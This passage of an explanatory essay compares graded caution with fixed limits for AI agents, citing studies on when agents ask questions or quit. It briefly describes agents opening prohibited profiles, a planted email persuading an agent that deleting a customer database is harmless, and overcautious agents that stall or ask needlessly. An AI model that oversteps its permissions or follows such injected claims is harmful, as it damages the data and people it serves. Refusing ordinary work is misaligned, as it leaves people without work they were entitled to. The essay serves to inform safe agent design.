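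The harness affected how often agents asked. Agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with incomplete instructions under three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent under the fourth, NullClaw. An agent's caution therefore depends partly on the software around the model, which developers can change without retraining the model.

A model can write several programs for the same request and ask the user a question when the programs behave differently. This is the ensemble method with programs in place of networks. According to *CONTRA* (2026), it produces many unnecessary questions, while models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* tries to filter out the unnecessary questions. It struck the best balance between unnecessary and missed questions among the methods compared, on one benchmark with four coding agents.

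Training can also improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for about 84 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. The second figure matters because an agent could score perfectly on the first by always asking, which would make it exhausting to use. This agent still missed about one vague instruction in seven, and a single vague request is an easier test than a long task with an unstated rule.

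An agent may never be able to stop asking safely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask during long tasks, cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. A mouse saves effort by getting used to a harmless disc, but an agent that gets used to uneventful work and stops asking could be unprepared for a rare disaster.

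Declining a task is the simplest careful response. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told agents that they could quit a task when they lacked confidence, and tested 12 models with simulated tools. With explicit instructions to quit, safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This result supports giving agents a way to stop. But the test concentrates on risky situations, where an agent that quits probably gives up little useful work. It might give up more in everyday tasks.

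### What grading preserves

The main argument for graded caution is that most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions would do harm, and a detector flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The detector flags nine harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones. An agent that stops at every flag loses about 50 useful actions to prevent nine harms. If it checks each flagged action instead, and the checks are accurate, it prevents the same nine harms and keeps the useful work.

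The check also gives the agent information, as looking out of the tunnel did for the mouse. Graded caution can also cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. Nobody told the cautious driving agent that road obstacles were harmful, but it slowed down because its networks disagreed about them.

However, the agent has to detect when caution is needed, and each experiment has shown a way this can fail. Networks can all make the same false prediction, a compressed summary can omit the danger, and a language model may not identify anything it should ask about.

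### What fixed stops do better

A fixed stop forbids an action regardless of how dangerous the agent estimates it to be, so it still works when the estimate is poor. For example, an agent whose account lacks permission to open private profiles cannot open one, even if it has not noticed that the profile is private.

A fixed stop is also easier to verify than graded caution. Huang and colleagues could check a log to see whether an agent had opened a forbidden file. To check whether an agent was suitably cautious, they would have had to decide how dangerous each action looked at the time and what response the danger called for, and reasonable people would disagree.

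When an agent's caution depends on its estimate of danger, others can change its behavior by changing that estimate. A web page or an email might tell the agent that a customer database is only test data, so that deleting it seems harmless. If the agent believes the message, graded caution makes it less careful. A prohibition on deleting databases would prevent the deletion if software outside the model enforced it. If the prohibition is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, someone may still persuade the agent to ignore it.

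Graded caution can also fail when small risks add up. Suppose an agent accepts any action with less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and takes 100 actions with a 0.9 percent chance each. Every action is within the limit, but if the chances are independent, the probability of harm at some point is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60 percent. A 5 percent limit on total risk would have stopped the agent after five actions.

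Fixed stops avoid this problem only if they apply to the total. A rule against payments above $10,000 does not prevent ten payments of $9,000, but a limit of $10,000 a day does. The limit on total risk is a kind of hybrid, because it is fixed but relies on the agent's estimate of the risk of each step.

### Inspection that does harm

A mouse that looks around exposes itself to the owl, but when an agent inspects something, it may expose someone else to harm. An agent that opens a medical record to find out whether it is confidential has already read it, and one that tests a command on a live system may break the system. In *AM-Bench*, an agent that opened a prohibited profile failed the constraint check even if it finished the task perfectly. An agent can reduce such harm by asking the owner, reading a description of the file instead of its contents, or trying the command on a copy.

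An animal that misjudges danger usually suffers the harm itself, and natural selection has shaped its caution accordingly. An artificial agent's mistake can harm someone else. The simulated mouse and the agent in the fatal environment learned to avoid their own capture or death, but the same methods would not by themselves teach an agent to avoid injuring a bystander. An agent's uncertainty does not measure that harm either. For example, an agent can be certain that an email will reach its recipients and still fail to predict that it will embarrass one of them.

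Someone therefore has to define harm to others, including harm caused by stopping, and build that definition into the agent's training or the limits on its actions. An agent that quits halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave them unusable, and a driverless car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

### Graded caution below a fixed limit

Designers can combine the two approaches by placing a fixed limit on the worst actions and letting the agent grade its responses to everything else. Factory robots already work roughly this way, slowing as a person approaches and keeping a protective stop.

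For example, a company might ask an agent to remove duplicates from its customer records. The agent reads the records and prepares its changes on a copy, where a mistake does no harm. If it can't tell whether two entries are the same person, it asks. It waits for approval before changing the live records, and keeps the old version so anyone can restore it. Its account does not have permission to delete the backups.

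In this arrangement, the agent's judgment determines how long the task takes and how many questions the agent asks. If its judgment fails, it may merge the wrong customer records, but the company can recover from that. Unless the permissions are faulty, the agent cannot destroy the backups because of a bad estimate, a persuasive email or a long series of harmless-looking steps.

Fixed limits suit harms that are severe, hard to reverse and easy to describe in advance. Deleting backups meets all three conditions, while embarrassing a customer is hard to define precisely enough for a rule. If designers set too many limits, the agent will stall, as the robot arm did when it treated everything unfamiliar as unsafe. If they set too few, they rely more on the agent to notice danger, which the agents in *AM-Bench* rarely did.

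A fixed limit can also weaken caution about the actions it still allows, because the agent or the people who supervise it may come to assume that anything the software permits is safe. Designers could test for this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a fixed limit and counting how often the agents ask before taking a risky action that the limit does not cover.
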